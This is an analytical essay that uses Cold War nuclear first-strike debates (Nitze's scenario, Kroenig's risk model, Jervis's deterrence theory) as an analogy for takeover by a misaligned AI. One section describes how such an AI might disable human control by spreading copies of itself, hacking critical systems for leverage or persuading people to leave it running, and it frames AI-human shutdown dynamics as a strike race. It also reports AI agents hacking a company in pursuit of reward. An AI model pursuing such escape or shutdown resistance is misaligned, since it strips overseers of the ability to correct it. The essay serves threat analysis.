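# Nuclear first-strike capability and windows of vulnerability as an analogy for AI takeover

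## Disarming strikes, retaliation and the question about AI

A nuclear first-strike capability, which strategists also call a disarming capability, is the ability to destroy so much of an opponent's nuclear force that it could not retaliate, or could do only tolerable damage in return. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might acquire one, and American strategists argued for decades over whether such a capability would matter if it were never used. Some writers on artificial intelligence now make a related claim, that once an AI system with unwanted goals could defeat human opposition, the outcome is decided, even if the system has not yet acted. The nuclear debate is older and has a worked-out vocabulary.

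### Two states and their missiles

Suppose that states A and B each keep 100 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and that a warhead aimed at a silo has a 70 percent chance of destroying it. If A fires all its missiles, it destroys about 70 of B's, leaving B with about 30 and A with none. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), a background paper for the US Senate, describes such an attack as self-disarming. Analysts in the 1960s thought missiles in silos were close to invulnerable for this reason.

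Suppose A now puts ten warheads on each missile and can aim each one at a different target (such warheads are called MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). A can then send two warheads at every silo by firing only 20 missiles. If the two warheads succeed or fail independently, a silo survives with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so B would keep about nine missiles and A would keep 80. Assuming independence is generous to A, since the explosion of one warhead can wreck the next one on its way in. Still, the balance after a strike would now favor A. A has not launched anything yet, and B's hundred missiles, its cities and its government are intact, which raises the question of what, if anything, has changed.

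An attack on B's silos would be a counterforce attack, one that targets an opponent's weapons and command systems. A countervalue attack targets cities and industry. In his chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Michael Gerson traces the distinction to two American books from 1946. In *The Absolute Weapon*, Bernard Brodie treated the atomic bomb mainly as a threat to cities and hoped the ability to retaliate would prevent war. In *There Will Be No Time*, William Borden expected nuclear forces to attack each other first and leave the cities for later.

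Does A have a first-strike capability once it can cut B's force from 100 missiles to nine? That depends on what nine missiles could do to A, and on what A's leaders would put up with. If they would accept the loss of several cities, A has the capability. If they would not, then B has a second-strike capability: it can absorb an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. The same nine missiles can support either description. The definitions therefore contain a judgement about what A's leaders would bear, and no count of silos and warheads will supply it. (A "first strike", without the word "capability", is a weaker notion. In the Congressional Budget Office's glossary it means only that one side uses strategic nuclear weapons before the other has used any.)

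B could also attack first. If B's leaders see A preparing to launch and fire before it can, their attack is preemptive, because they think A is about to attack. If they learn that A will have its ten-warhead missiles in three years and attack now, while A's force is still weak, their attack is preventive, because they expect power to shift toward A. Unlike a preemptive attacker, a preventive attacker need not believe that the other side plans to attack.

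Preemption is most tempting when both sides are exposed. If B has the same ten-warhead missiles as A, whichever state fires first ends up with 80 missiles against nine. Neither may want a war, but in a crisis each has reason to attack first because it fears being attacked first, a condition called crisis instability. James Acton, in another chapter of Colby and Gerson, takes the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling but cautions that Schelling never held that such fears were the only cause of nuclear war, or even the main one. Schelling was writing about relations that some other dispute had already brought close to breaking down.

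B's exposure may also be temporary. If A's new missiles arrive in three years and B's replacement for its silos in six, B faces a window of vulnerability, a limited period in which a first strike could destroy its forces. In American politics the phrase refers to the window feared for the early 1980s, whose existence came to be disputed, but the worry is older. In November 1950, according to Gerson, the Central Intelligence Agency thought that the Soviet Union might deliberately provoke a war when its relative strength peaked, in about 1952. American officials were worried even though the United States had 428 atomic weapons in 1951 and the Soviet Union had 25. They feared the larger Soviet conventional army and the advantage they expected surprise to give.

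### What an attacker can reach

Real nuclear forces are harder to destroy than B's, because the large nuclear powers do not keep all their weapons in silos. Leitenberg (2026) divides counterforce targets into soft ones, such as airbases and naval harbours, and hard ones, chiefly missile silos and hardened command posts. Bombers on an airfield are soft targets, but they can take off before a missile arrives. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that crews on alert needed three to six minutes to get their aircraft safely away, while a missile launched from a submarine would take ten to fifteen minutes to reach the base. Only 30 percent of American B-52 bombers were on alert in peacetime, and an attacker could expect to destroy most of the rest.

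A missile in a silo cannot be moved, so only the silo's concrete protects it, and the attacker's accuracy matters more than anything else. By the same office's figures, a one-megaton warhead had less than a 50 percent chance of destroying a strong silo if half of such warheads landed within 1,200 feet of their target. If half landed within 600 feet, the chance rose to almost 90 percent. A submarine in port is as easy to destroy as a parked bomber, but one at sea is safe as long as the attacker cannot find it.

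In 1978 submarine missiles carried about half of all American warheads. The office concluded that the United States could still inflict devastating retaliation after a successful attack on its land-based missiles. It also noted that the Soviet Union would probably consider a strike to limit its own losses only in an extreme crisis, when most American bombers would be on alert and harder to destroy.

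So A may be able to destroy B's silos without being able to disarm B. Much of the Cold War argument was about how important the first ability was without the second.

### Misaligned AI and the parts of the analogy

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users do not want. Developers could build one by accident because they train modern systems, in part by rewarding outputs they like, rather than writing in goals line by line. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways this can go wrong. First, the reward is only a stand-in for what people want, and a capable system may find unintended ways to collect it. Second, the reward acts on what the system does, and many different goals could lie behind the same behaviour, so a system that behaves well in training may behave quite differently elsewhere.

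Rendall and colleagues cite some evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, including August 2026 reports by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. The larger worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human being. Such a system could be dangerous without malice or consciousness, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and power, and almost impossible to reach once the system is switched off. Whether this reasoning describes real future systems remains contested. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned AI of this kind poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

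In the analogy with nuclear strategy, the misaligned AI takes the place of state A, the attacker. It may be one system or a great many copies acting together. Humanity takes the place of state B, which is already a stretch, because humanity has no single government, no shared early warning and nobody who could order a response on behalf of everyone. (There is another scenario in which one state uses AI to find a rival's submarines or to shoot down its missiles. That is the old nuclear problem with new equipment, and both parties to it are still states.)

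In this analogy, the arsenal is whatever people could use to stop the AI system. They can switch it off or retrain it, they control the buildings and electricity it runs on, and they have police and armies if those fail. Most of these means were not designed as a deterrent, and people can't count them as they can count missile silos in satellite images. A disarming strike would be anything that put these means out of use, and it might involve no explosions. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself over the internet or hack into critical systems for bargaining leverage. The system might also persuade people to leave it running.

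Retaliation is the hardest part of the analogy to apply to AI. B's surviving missiles deter A because A has cities to lose. An AI has no cities, but it does have hardware, electricity and goals that it might fail to achieve, and human retaliation would have to threaten those after the AI had made its move. How much people could still threaten depends on how much the AI still needed them. They would have little left to hit if it ran on machines that they could not reach and that it could repair without help, but a good deal if it depended on power stations and chip factories with human staff. On this reading, a human second-strike capability consists largely in the AI's dependence on people. People would also have a much better reason than B to carry out their threat, because nuclear retaliation saves none of B's citizens, whereas a late but successful shutdown would both punish the AI and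 protect people.

Humans could also make the first move. Rendall and colleagues describe a case where people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI anticipates that they may shut it down. Both might then have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate, the same crisis instability that can arise between nuclear states. Shutting down an AI because it seems about to act would be preemptive, while shutting it down because of what its successors could do in two years would be preventive.

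Windows of vulnerability carry over less neatly to AI. B's window closes when its new forces arrive. Rendall and colleagues hold that the only chance to stop a determined superintelligence would come before it became one. If so, the AI is vulnerable first and humanity afterwards, and the argument includes no date on which humanity's window would close.

### Two claims about an unused capability

Even with every missile still in place, A's capability may have changed B's behaviour. B's leaders believe that A could destroy their silos, so they might give way in a border dispute. This is a bargaining effect, a change in what others do because they believe that a capability exists. James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary in the mid-1970s, described a similar fear in a passage that the Congressional Budget Office quotes. He thought a side able to remove the other's capacity for limited nuclear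 responses might find ways of "extracting concessions without triggering the final holocaust".

However, the effects on bargaining may be unwelcome to the state that holds the capability. B might respond by putting its forces on alert, building submarines or attacking. According to Acton, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The news appears to have contributed to his decision to send nuclear missiles to Cuba. Because these effects depend on what B believes, a convincing bluff could have the same effect as a real capability, and a capability that nobody suspected would have none.

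The other claim, that the outcome is settled, is stronger. It means that the result will be the same whatever B, the weaker side, does, provided A then makes the best use of its forces. A bargaining effect concerns which course of action B chooses. If the outcome is settled, neither B's choice nor B's knowledge of A's capability makes any difference to the result.

This definition requires someone to say which result they mean. B may be certain to lose but still able to decide how much damage A suffers, in which case only the winner is settled. The definition also assumes that A acts. If A never attacks, B's missiles stay in their silos. Calling the outcome settled therefore means that it now depends on A's choice, and predicting what will happen requires a further premise about what A wants. Anyone who makes this claim about a misaligned AI needs to explain its goals as well as its strength.

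Evidence of a bargaining effect is not necessarily evidence of a settled outcome, and may be evidence against one, because a threat is useful to A mainly when B still has something to withhold or could at least harm A for taking it.

Some American strategists held that a country able to destroy its opponent's missiles could turn events in its favour without firing a shot, because a victim whose cities were still standing would not risk them by retaliating against the attacker's cities. *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities* (Builder, 1978) recommended that the United States acquire such capabilities for a first strike, and argued that they would deter conflict more than invite it. Advocates of what the Congressional Budget Office called finite deterrence replied that a reliable threat to retaliate against cities is enough, whatever else the opponent could destroy. Schelling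 and others who worked on crisis stability thought the main effect of a disarming capability was to make war more likely. These camps sometimes overlapped, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that Schelling himself advocated nuclear coercion as well as stability. Scholars of nuclear latency ask whether a state gains influence from the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, even if it has not built any.

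Some writers on AI think that the ability to prevail settles the outcome. They draw on Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Others, including the philosopher Simon Goldstein, ask whether AI and humanity would go to war as states do. In their view, much depends on the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it later. Still others doubt that any AI could rely on a disarming strike. The political scientist James Fearon, for instance, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence.

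## The case that an unused disarming capability shifts outcomes

Paul Nitze pressed this case harder than any other American strategist. A former secretary of the Navy and deputy secretary of defense, he served from 1969 to 1974 on the American delegation to SALT, the arms limitation talks with the Soviet Union. By the time he left, he thought the Soviet Union was building missiles that could destroy most of the American land-based force, though he did not expect Moscow to fire them. In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, published in the winter of 1974–75, he wrote that the Soviet Union did not want a nuclear war and would not want one even with overwhelming superiority. He drew on the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz for the idea that an aggressor would always prefer to get what he wants without fighting. Nitze worried about how much the Soviet Union might get that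 way.

### The Nitze scenario

Nitze gave the argument its fullest form in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976. The Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), the record of a congressional hearing, reprints the article together with a letter in which he answered his critics. Officials in the Carter administration later spoke of "Paul Nitze's scenario", according to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*. It runs roughly as follows:

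1. The Soviet Union attacks American missile silos, bomber bases and submarines in port. It spares the cities and keeps much of its own force in reserve.
2. The American weapons that survive can destroy Soviet cities, but they can do little to the Soviet missiles still in their silos.
3. If the president attacks Soviet cities, the Soviet reserve will destroy American ones. He therefore gives in.
4. Leaders on both sides can see all this beforehand. So the president gives in during the crisis, and the Soviet Union never has to attack.

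The opening strike has to leave the Soviet Union with a reserve to threaten with. Nitze assumed that Soviet warheads would land, on average, within about an eighth of a nautical mile of a silo. A warhead that worked would have an 85 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two warheads, allowing for some that failed, would have a 92 percent chance. Attacking 1,000 silos with two warheads each, at about 2,000 pounds of missile payload per warhead, would take four million pounds. He thought the Soviet Union might soon have ten to twelve million pounds of payload on its multiple-warhead missiles alone, so the attack would use between a third and two-fifths of it.

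Nitze cared most about the balance after such an attack. An attacker improves its relative position whenever it destroys a larger share of the other side's force than it uses of its own. If A has ten units of payload and B has five, and A uses four to destroy three, A's advantage grows from two to one to three to one. If A has to use seven to destroy the same three, its advantage shrinks to three to two. T. K. Jones, who had been Nitze's technical adviser at SALT, made a more elaborate calculation in which the United States shot back at Soviet forces. By his figures, a Soviet attack in 1970 would have eliminated Moscow's lead in payload, but an attack from 1976 on would have increased it. Nitze vouched for the calculation but did not publish all its assumptions, partly for secrecy, which made it hard for anyone outside government to check.

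In a paper submitted to the hearing, the physicist Richard Garwin questioned whether the strike would work at all. He suggested that a thicket of steel rods around each silo, costing about $60,000, would break up most incoming warheads before they went off.

Nitze's calculations included the American submarines and bombers, though his critics complained that he had forgotten them. He argued that after a successful Soviet first strike, they would be poor weapons against the remaining Soviet missiles. A bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft came to a similar view in 1983. It found that most hardened Soviet targets could withstand the American missiles other than the newer Minutemen, according to a passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005), a history friendly to counterforce.

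The president could still attack targets other than cities, because a submarine's warheads can destroy airfields, naval bases and army depots. The scenario holds only if these attacks would be useless or would kill so many people that Moscow would treat them as attacks on cities. The Carter administration evidently hoped neither was true. *The Nitze Scenario* describes how administration officials worked on limited nuclear options so that no president would have to choose between attacking Soviet cities and surrendering.

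Estimates of how many Americans an attack on the silos would kill had ranged from 800,000 to 22 million, and Nitze's critics thought that a death toll near the top of the range would make retaliation certain. Nitze replied in his letter that the number hardly mattered. Even if the first strike killed 20 million people, a war that went on to the cities would kill at least 110 million, and the president could save the other 90 million by not retaliating. Nitze distinguished between declaratory policy, what a government says it will do, and action policy, what it would actually do. He thought a threat to destroy Soviet cities in revenge was a declaratory policy that no rational president would carry out.

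Nitze also thought the Soviet Union had less to fear from retaliation. Its civil defense manual estimated that evacuation and shelters would hold deaths to three or four percent of the population, even after a direct attack on the cities. He allowed that the manual might be too optimistic, but he took the program seriously. He does not explain how the Soviet Union could evacuate its cities and still surprise the United States, and it is hard to see how it could. Moving tens of millions of people takes time, and American satellites and diplomats would notice. The United States could then put its bombers on alert and send its submarines to sea, which would leave fewer weapons exposed to a first strike.

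The last step of the argument is that a first-strike capability can affect diplomacy without a war. If the president knows that he would give in after losing his missiles, he does better to give way early, over Berlin or the Persian Gulf, when he would lose less. Soviet leaders know this too, so they press their demands. Nitze thought they had learned this as the weaker side in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American nuclear superiority had, in his view, persuaded them to retreat. He conceded that he could not prove this, and recalled from taking part in the crisis that the Americans had put much more weight on their control of the sea around Cuba.

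*The Nitze Scenario* gives two different answers to how sure Soviet leaders must be that the president would give in. In one passage, the chance that a president would surrender is "extraordinarily slim", though real enough to encourage Soviet risk-taking. In another, which reports Nitze's remarks at Yale in 1978, Soviet leaders know that no president would attack their cities. The second answer makes the argument work, but it requires Soviet leaders to know how someone they barely know would act under extreme stress. If the first is right, a Soviet strike on the silos would almost certainly have led to the destruction of Soviet cities, and a president who understood that had little reason to yield in advance.

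Nitze's proposals were more modest than his diagnosis might suggest. He doubted that the United States could regain the ability to win a nuclear war, and he granted that a large surviving force under good control could still deter even when the ratios were bad. He mainly wanted to make the first step of the scenario, a Soviet attack on the missile silos, harder to carry out. Under his plan, the United States would build about 10,000 shelters in the western desert and move a smaller number of missiles among them at random, for about $1.5 billion a year. The Soviet Union would then need eight million pounds of payload to destroy 72 percent of the shelters, twice what it needed to destroy 92 percent of the silos.

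### Running more risk than the other side

In August 1977 Nitze argued about war casualties with Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense. According to Brown's report to the president, Nitze said that a war with 100 million Soviet and 70 million American casualties was distinctly different from one with the numbers reversed, and that the United States would act differently as a result. Brown did not think anyone could distinguish between catastrophes of that size, and he thought the estimates were too uncertain to support the distinction anyway.

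The political scientist Matthew Kroenig has since built a theory on Nitze's side of this disagreement. It starts from Thomas Schelling's idea of a competition in risk taking, as a review from NDU Press (2018) explains. Two nuclear states in a crisis cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would ruin them both, but they can let the situation get more dangerous, by putting forces on alert or sending ships toward each other, until one of them finds the risk too high and backs down. Scholars who followed Schelling tended to think that the outcome depended on resolve, meaning the willingness to risk nuclear war, rather than on the number of warheads each side had. Kroenig (2013) combined the two explanations in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*. In his theory, a state with a superior force expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run more risk.

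The argument can be modeled as a state choosing whether to hold on or back down in a crisis. Winning is worth v, disaster is a loss of c, and backing down is worth zero. If the state holds on, it faces disaster with probability p and otherwise wins, so its expected gain is (1 − p)v − pc. This is positive as long as p is less than v/(v + c), which is the largest risk the state will accept.

Suppose winning is worth 10 to each side. State B would lose 100 in a nuclear war, so it will accept a risk of war of up to 10/110, or about 9 percent. State A has a better force and can destroy many of B's weapons before they are launched, so it would lose only 40 and will accept a risk of up to 10/50, or 20 percent. If the risk rises slowly, B backs down at around 9 percent, and A gets its way because of counterforce weapons it never fired. If both know these numbers from the start, B may prefer not to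 enter the crisis at all.

Kroenig's version assumes less than Nitze's. It requires only a chance that events get out of hand, not a deliberate Soviet attack and a president who surrenders after it. It also works without a full disarming capability, because any reduction in the damage that A expects raises the risk A will accept. A perfect first strike is the extreme case, where c is close to zero and A will accept almost any risk.

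The formula also applies to Nitze's scenario, where p is the chance that the president retaliates after losing his silos. If Soviet leaders value victory at 10 and would lose 100 to retaliation, they should attack only if they are more than 90 percent sure that he won't retaliate. If civil defense has cut their losses to 40, they need to be only 80 percent sure. The lower threshold explains why Nitze paid so much attention to Soviet shelters, but Soviet leaders would still need to be very confident that the president would surrender.

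The theory doesn't settle how much superiority can be worth when the two sides care unequally about the dispute. The largest risk a side will accept depends only on the ratio of v to c. In the example, A has the advantage because B would suffer two and a half times as much, but B can cancel that advantage by caring two and a half times as much about winning. If winning is worth 25 to B, B will also accept a risk of 20 percent (25/125). If it is worth 30, B will hold out longer than A, despite having the worse arsenal. The stakes in a crisis are often unequal, since a state defending its own territory usually cares more than a distant power with an interest in the region.

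The size of the disaster also matters. If both sides' losses were ten times larger, B would lose 1,000 and A would lose 400. The ratio would be unchanged, but B would now accept a risk of about 1 percent and A about 2.4 percent. To make use of that difference, a leader would have to estimate the risk of nuclear war to within about a percentage point, and no leader can do that. Brown's objection goes further, because if leaders regard every war above a certain level of destruction as equally bad, c is the same for both sides and the advantage disappears.

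Kroenig's theory seems most plausible where one side's losses would be terrible and the other's bearable. It seems least plausible where both sides would be destroyed as working societies, which looks much more like the situation of the Soviet Union and the United States in the 1970s. Kroenig still thinks the historical record supports him. He reports that states with larger arsenals have tended to win nuclear crises. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann dispute this finding, and Kroenig (2013) defended it against them on the blog The Duck of Minerva.

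### Arsenals that become easier to destroy

All of this matters little unless a near-disarming strike on a large nuclear power is possible, and Nitze thought it was. In his 1974–75 article, he imagined a Soviet attack on 1,200 fixed targets, 400,000 square miles of sky into which American bombers might have escaped, and 100 patches of ocean, each with a submarine somewhere in it. Using made-up but not absurd figures for the weapons required, he calculated that the attack would take about seven million pounds of payload, out of a Soviet total that he thought could reach 15 million or more. He warned that the figures were only illustrative. The weakest assumption concerns the submarines, since the Soviet navy would first have had to locate each one to within 300 square miles.

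Herman Kahn, a strategist who testified at the same 1976 hearing as Nitze, was not at all sure that both superpowers had a reliable second-strike capability, though most people believed they did. No one had ever used these systems in a war. He said that in peacetime every force is invulnerable as far as its owners know, because they repair the defects they know about. He noted that people had firmly believed Singapore was invulnerable until the Second World War showed otherwise.

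Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, updated this argument in 2006 with a computer model of an American surprise attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces. Those forces had shrunk and decayed since the Soviet collapse, while American missiles had become more accurate. The model used standard public formulas and allowed for American warheads that missed or failed. Lieber and Press assumed that Russia was at its ordinary peacetime readiness, with most submarines in port and most mobile missiles in their garrisons, and that the attack exploited gaps in Russian early warning. In the main case, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian missile, submarine and bomber base. The result held when they made the American weapons somewhat less accurate or less reliable, or the Russian silos harder. They did not claim that a real attack was certain to succeed.

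The argument depends heavily on the assumption about readiness. A capability that would work in a surprise peacetime attack may not work in a crisis, which is the situation Nitze and Kroenig are concerned with. Once a crisis begins, Russia can send its submarines to sea and its mobile missiles into the forests, so the American advantage shrinks just as the bargaining starts. An American president could still strike before Russia dispersed its forces, but then he would be using the capability rather than benefiting from having it.

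In 2017 Lieber and Press argued that the problem goes beyond Russia. States have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening or hiding them. Better accuracy makes hardening less useful, and better sensors, such as those on satellites and drones, make hiding less useful. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of state B's 100 silos. If each warhead has a 70 percent chance of success, B keeps about nine missiles, but if the chance is 90 percent, B keeps about one. Accurate weapons can also be smaller, so an attack would kill fewer civilians and the attacker might be less reluctant to launch it.

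Lieber and Press concluded that a state cannot assume its weapons will survive a first strike, and that cutting an arsenal gives the attacker fewer targets to find. They did not conclude that every arsenal is now open to a disarming strike. If they are right, Kroenig's c can fall a long way for a state that faces a small nuclear power. Yet one surviving missile may be enough to destroy a city. An attacker who expects one missile to survive faces more than a hundredth of the damage that a hundred would do, because the first missile will go to the most valuable target.

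### Why both superpowers paid for it

One argument that nuclear superiority is useful, which Kroenig emphasizes, is that both superpowers spent so much to get it. In the online magazine Law & Liberty, he writes that his book on American nuclear strategy began with a puzzle. Scholars held that a small arsenal was enough to deter anyone, yet the United States kept thousands of warheads and had always sought advantages over its enemies. The scholars concluded that American policy was illogical, but Kroenig concluded that their theory was wrong. Nitze had reasoned similarly about Moscow, taking its enormous spending on strategic weapons as adequate evidence that Soviet leaders thought the nuclear balance important. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* lists Lieber and Press among several scholars who think states have constantly tried to cancel their rivals' nuclear advantages.

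The usual reply is that governments buy weapons for many reasons, and winning crises may not be one of them. *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* contains plenty of support for this reply, although it is critical of the people who make it. In the 1950s each American armed service favored the nuclear strategy that suited its budget. The Air Force, which had the bombers, wanted to attack Soviet forces. The Navy, which was about to get missile submarines, argued in 1959 that the ability to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centers was enough, and that 45 submarines would nearly provide it. General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, thought a few hundred missiles and a shrinking bomber force were enough, and wanted to emphasize ground troops.

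Counterforce was especially useful for justifying larger budgets because it had no natural limit. Every new Soviet silo was another target and a reason for more American warheads, whereas a list of cities stayed about the same length from year to year. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, turned away from counterforce in 1963 partly because the services, above all the Air Force, could use it to seek more money. The Air Force's interest has lasted, and *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, an Air University article critical of Kroenig, notes that his book is prominent on the reading list of the Air Force's chief of staff.

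Elections and alliances also created pressure to add to nuclear arsenals. A supposed Soviet lead in missiles was an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, though by Nitze's own account the gap never became a reality. In July 1976 Paul Warnke, later Carter's chief arms negotiator, told the future president that without new agreements, domestic and allied pressure would probably force the United States to build more weapons, even though they "would not mean anything in military terms". Nitze gave some less strategic reasons for the Soviet buildup: an existing commitment to heavy rockets, a lag in other technologies, and a tradition of favoring mass and size.

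These explanations are plausible but incomplete. McNamara announced in 1965 that American strategy rested on the ability to destroy Soviet society in retaliation, yet he never changed the war plan adopted in 1962, which aimed only 18 percent of American weapons at cities and industry. Campaign speeches can't easily explain that. The planners may simply have wanted to limit the damage if war came, which is a sensible reason to aim at missiles whether or not they expected the other side to make concessions before then.

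The United States did not always pursue superiority. It cut its planned force of Minuteman missiles from 2,000 to 1,000 in the 1960s and then aimed for parity. By Nitze's figures, inflation-adjusted annual American spending on strategic weapons in the mid-1970s was less than half what it had been between 1956 and 1962. If large budgets are evidence that leaders valued an advantage, smaller ones should be some evidence that they valued it less.

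The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) goes further than the bureaucratic reply, treating the belief that superiority matters as a mistake that has distorted American strategy and forces for decades. On that view, the spending resulted from the mistake, so it cannot be evidence that the belief is correct. But Nitze could still be partly right, because his argument was about what Soviet leaders believed. A government that wrongly thought its missiles gave it leverage might still have pushed harder in the Middle East. Neither country's budget can show whether an American president would have given way.

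## The case that only the ability to retaliate matters

Thirty years before Nitze published his scenario, Bernard Brodie argued that it hardly mattered which side had more atomic bombs. Some people thought the bomb favored whoever struck first, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed it, called it a weapon for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. A country gains little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before it loses its own. Even the winner of such a war would suffer far more destruction than Germany had just suffered in defeat, and Brodie thought no victory, even a guaranteed one, was worth that.

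He also thought that retaliation need not be certain to deter an attacker. A good chance of it would be enough, and so would the attacker's belief that there was a good chance. A government that wanted to prevent war should therefore make sure it could still hit back after an attack, and worry much less about having more bombs than its rival.

The political scientist Robert Jervis developed this idea into a theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). The revolution is a change in what military force can achieve once both sides have a second-strike capability, because the loser of a war can then still destroy the winner's society. Jervis wrote elsewhere that neither side could protect itself in an all-out war, so neither could win one. If that is right, a state with a secure retaliatory force is safe from deliberate attack even when its opponent has a much larger arsenal. Jervis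 expected peace between the superpowers, few crises, and political outcomes that depended little on the nuclear balance. Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, published thirty years after the book, collects four assessments of it and a reply by Jervis.

Kenneth Waltz, another leading theorist of international relations, reached a similar conclusion in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* by contrasting nuclear weapons with conventional ones. Comparing two armies is useful because the stronger one will probably win. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, cites his view that comparing nuclear forces is pointless if no state can be confident of disarming another.

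Jervis thought Nitze was using the wrong measure of victory. He agreed it was natural to ask which side would come out relatively better off, but that question leaves out whether the winner would wish it had never fought. In the earlier payload example, A's attack left B with two of its five units, and Jervis would ask what those two units could do to A's cities.

### McNamara's percentages

Robert McNamara's Pentagon tried to define how much retaliation was enough. Under his standard, called assured destruction, American forces had to be able to absorb a Soviet attack and then destroy a specified share of the Soviet population and economy. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, McNamara first set this at 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry, then later lowered it to 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry.

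The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the standard draws on a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. They described the lower percentages as McNamara's judgment, which the president and Congress accepted. The percentages could not be calculated, because they depended on what Soviet leaders would find unbearable. But the office could calculate where extra weapons stopped adding much damage. It estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads, or their equivalent, would kill 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Doubling the number to 200 would raise those percentages only to 21 and 72, and warheads beyond 200 would add even less.

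The standard did not determine how many missiles the United States built. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number acceptably large. The Air Force had wanted 2,400 to 10,000.

McNamara had earlier told the public that the United States would try to spare cities and limit the damage from a nuclear war. *Assured Destruction*, a chapter of the book *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, suggests that he changed course partly because talk of limiting damage was confusing the deterrent message. Donald Brennan, a critic who favored missile defenses, added "mutual" to "assured destruction" to get the acronym MAD.

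Jervis argued that mutual assured destruction was a fact and not a policy. Each superpower could destroy the other after any attack, whatever its own war plans were. Nitze's doubt that a rational president would retaliate against cities was an objection to the policy, but Jervis's version of deterrence doesn't require anyone to decide on retaliation calmly. Once a nuclear war has begun, equipment fails, commanders lose contact with their forces, and people act out of anger or fear. A Soviet leader considering a limited strike on American silos would know that it might end in the destruction of Soviet cities even if both governments wanted to stop.

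### When both sides would lose almost everything

Jervis and Kroenig both start from Schelling's competition in risk taking, so the earlier formula for the largest risk a state will accept, v/(v + c), applies to both arguments. Suppose winning is worth 10 to each side, and in a war B would lose 1,000 and A, which has better forces, would lose 800. B will accept a risk of 10/1,010, or about 1.0 percent, and A will accept 10/810, or about 1.2 percent. A's superiority reduces its loss by 200, twenty times what the dispute is worth, but raises the risk A will accept by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

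| Loss in a nuclear war | Largest risk accepted, if winning is worth 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 800 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 9.1% |
| 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 0 | any risk |

The two schools disagree about where on this table a superior nuclear power would fall. Kroenig's argument is strongest if superiority can reduce the holder's loss until it is not hugely larger than the prize. Jervis assumed that both sides' losses would stay far larger than anything they could win. At the top of the table, B can also cancel A's advantage by valuing the prize only 25 percent more, since 12.5/1,012.5 is also 1.2 percent.

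A could still win if leaders could measure the danger precisely enough to exploit so small a difference, but official estimates of the damage suggest that they couldn't. *The Effects of Nuclear War* reports executive branch estimates that a large American attack would kill between 50 million and 100 million Soviet citizens if they stayed where they were. An adviser who is unsure by a factor of two about the deaths on one side can't reliably tell a president that the other side's limit is 1.0 percent and his own is 1.2 percent.

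The differences between the two sides were often smaller than that uncertainty. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) projected that 75 million Americans, 65 million Soviet citizens and 115 million people in Western Europe would die if the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack on both military and urban targets in 1966. It is hard to imagine the Soviet Union gaining much bargaining advantage from losing ten million fewer people than the United States.

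A more serious difficulty is that the formula assumes a state loses nothing by backing down. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* considered a proposed standard under which retaliation would kill ten million Russians, and objected that Soviet leaders might sometimes expect to lose far more by waiting. If a state expects to lose d by holding back, the largest risk it will accept becomes (v + d)/(v + c). With v at 10, c at 1,000 and d at 500, that is about 50 percent. The same threat of retaliation deters much less when the state also expects heavy losses from holding back.

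### Why a few surviving weapons may be enough

In the roundtable, the political scientist Charles Glaser lists several advantages the retaliating side has over the attacker. A thermonuclear weapon destroys a vast area, and wealthy countries can afford thousands of them. To wreck an opponent's society, the retaliator has to hit only tens to a few hundred targets. It can also keep its weapons on several kinds of bases, some of them mobile. An attacker must therefore destroy an extraordinarily high percentage of the force.

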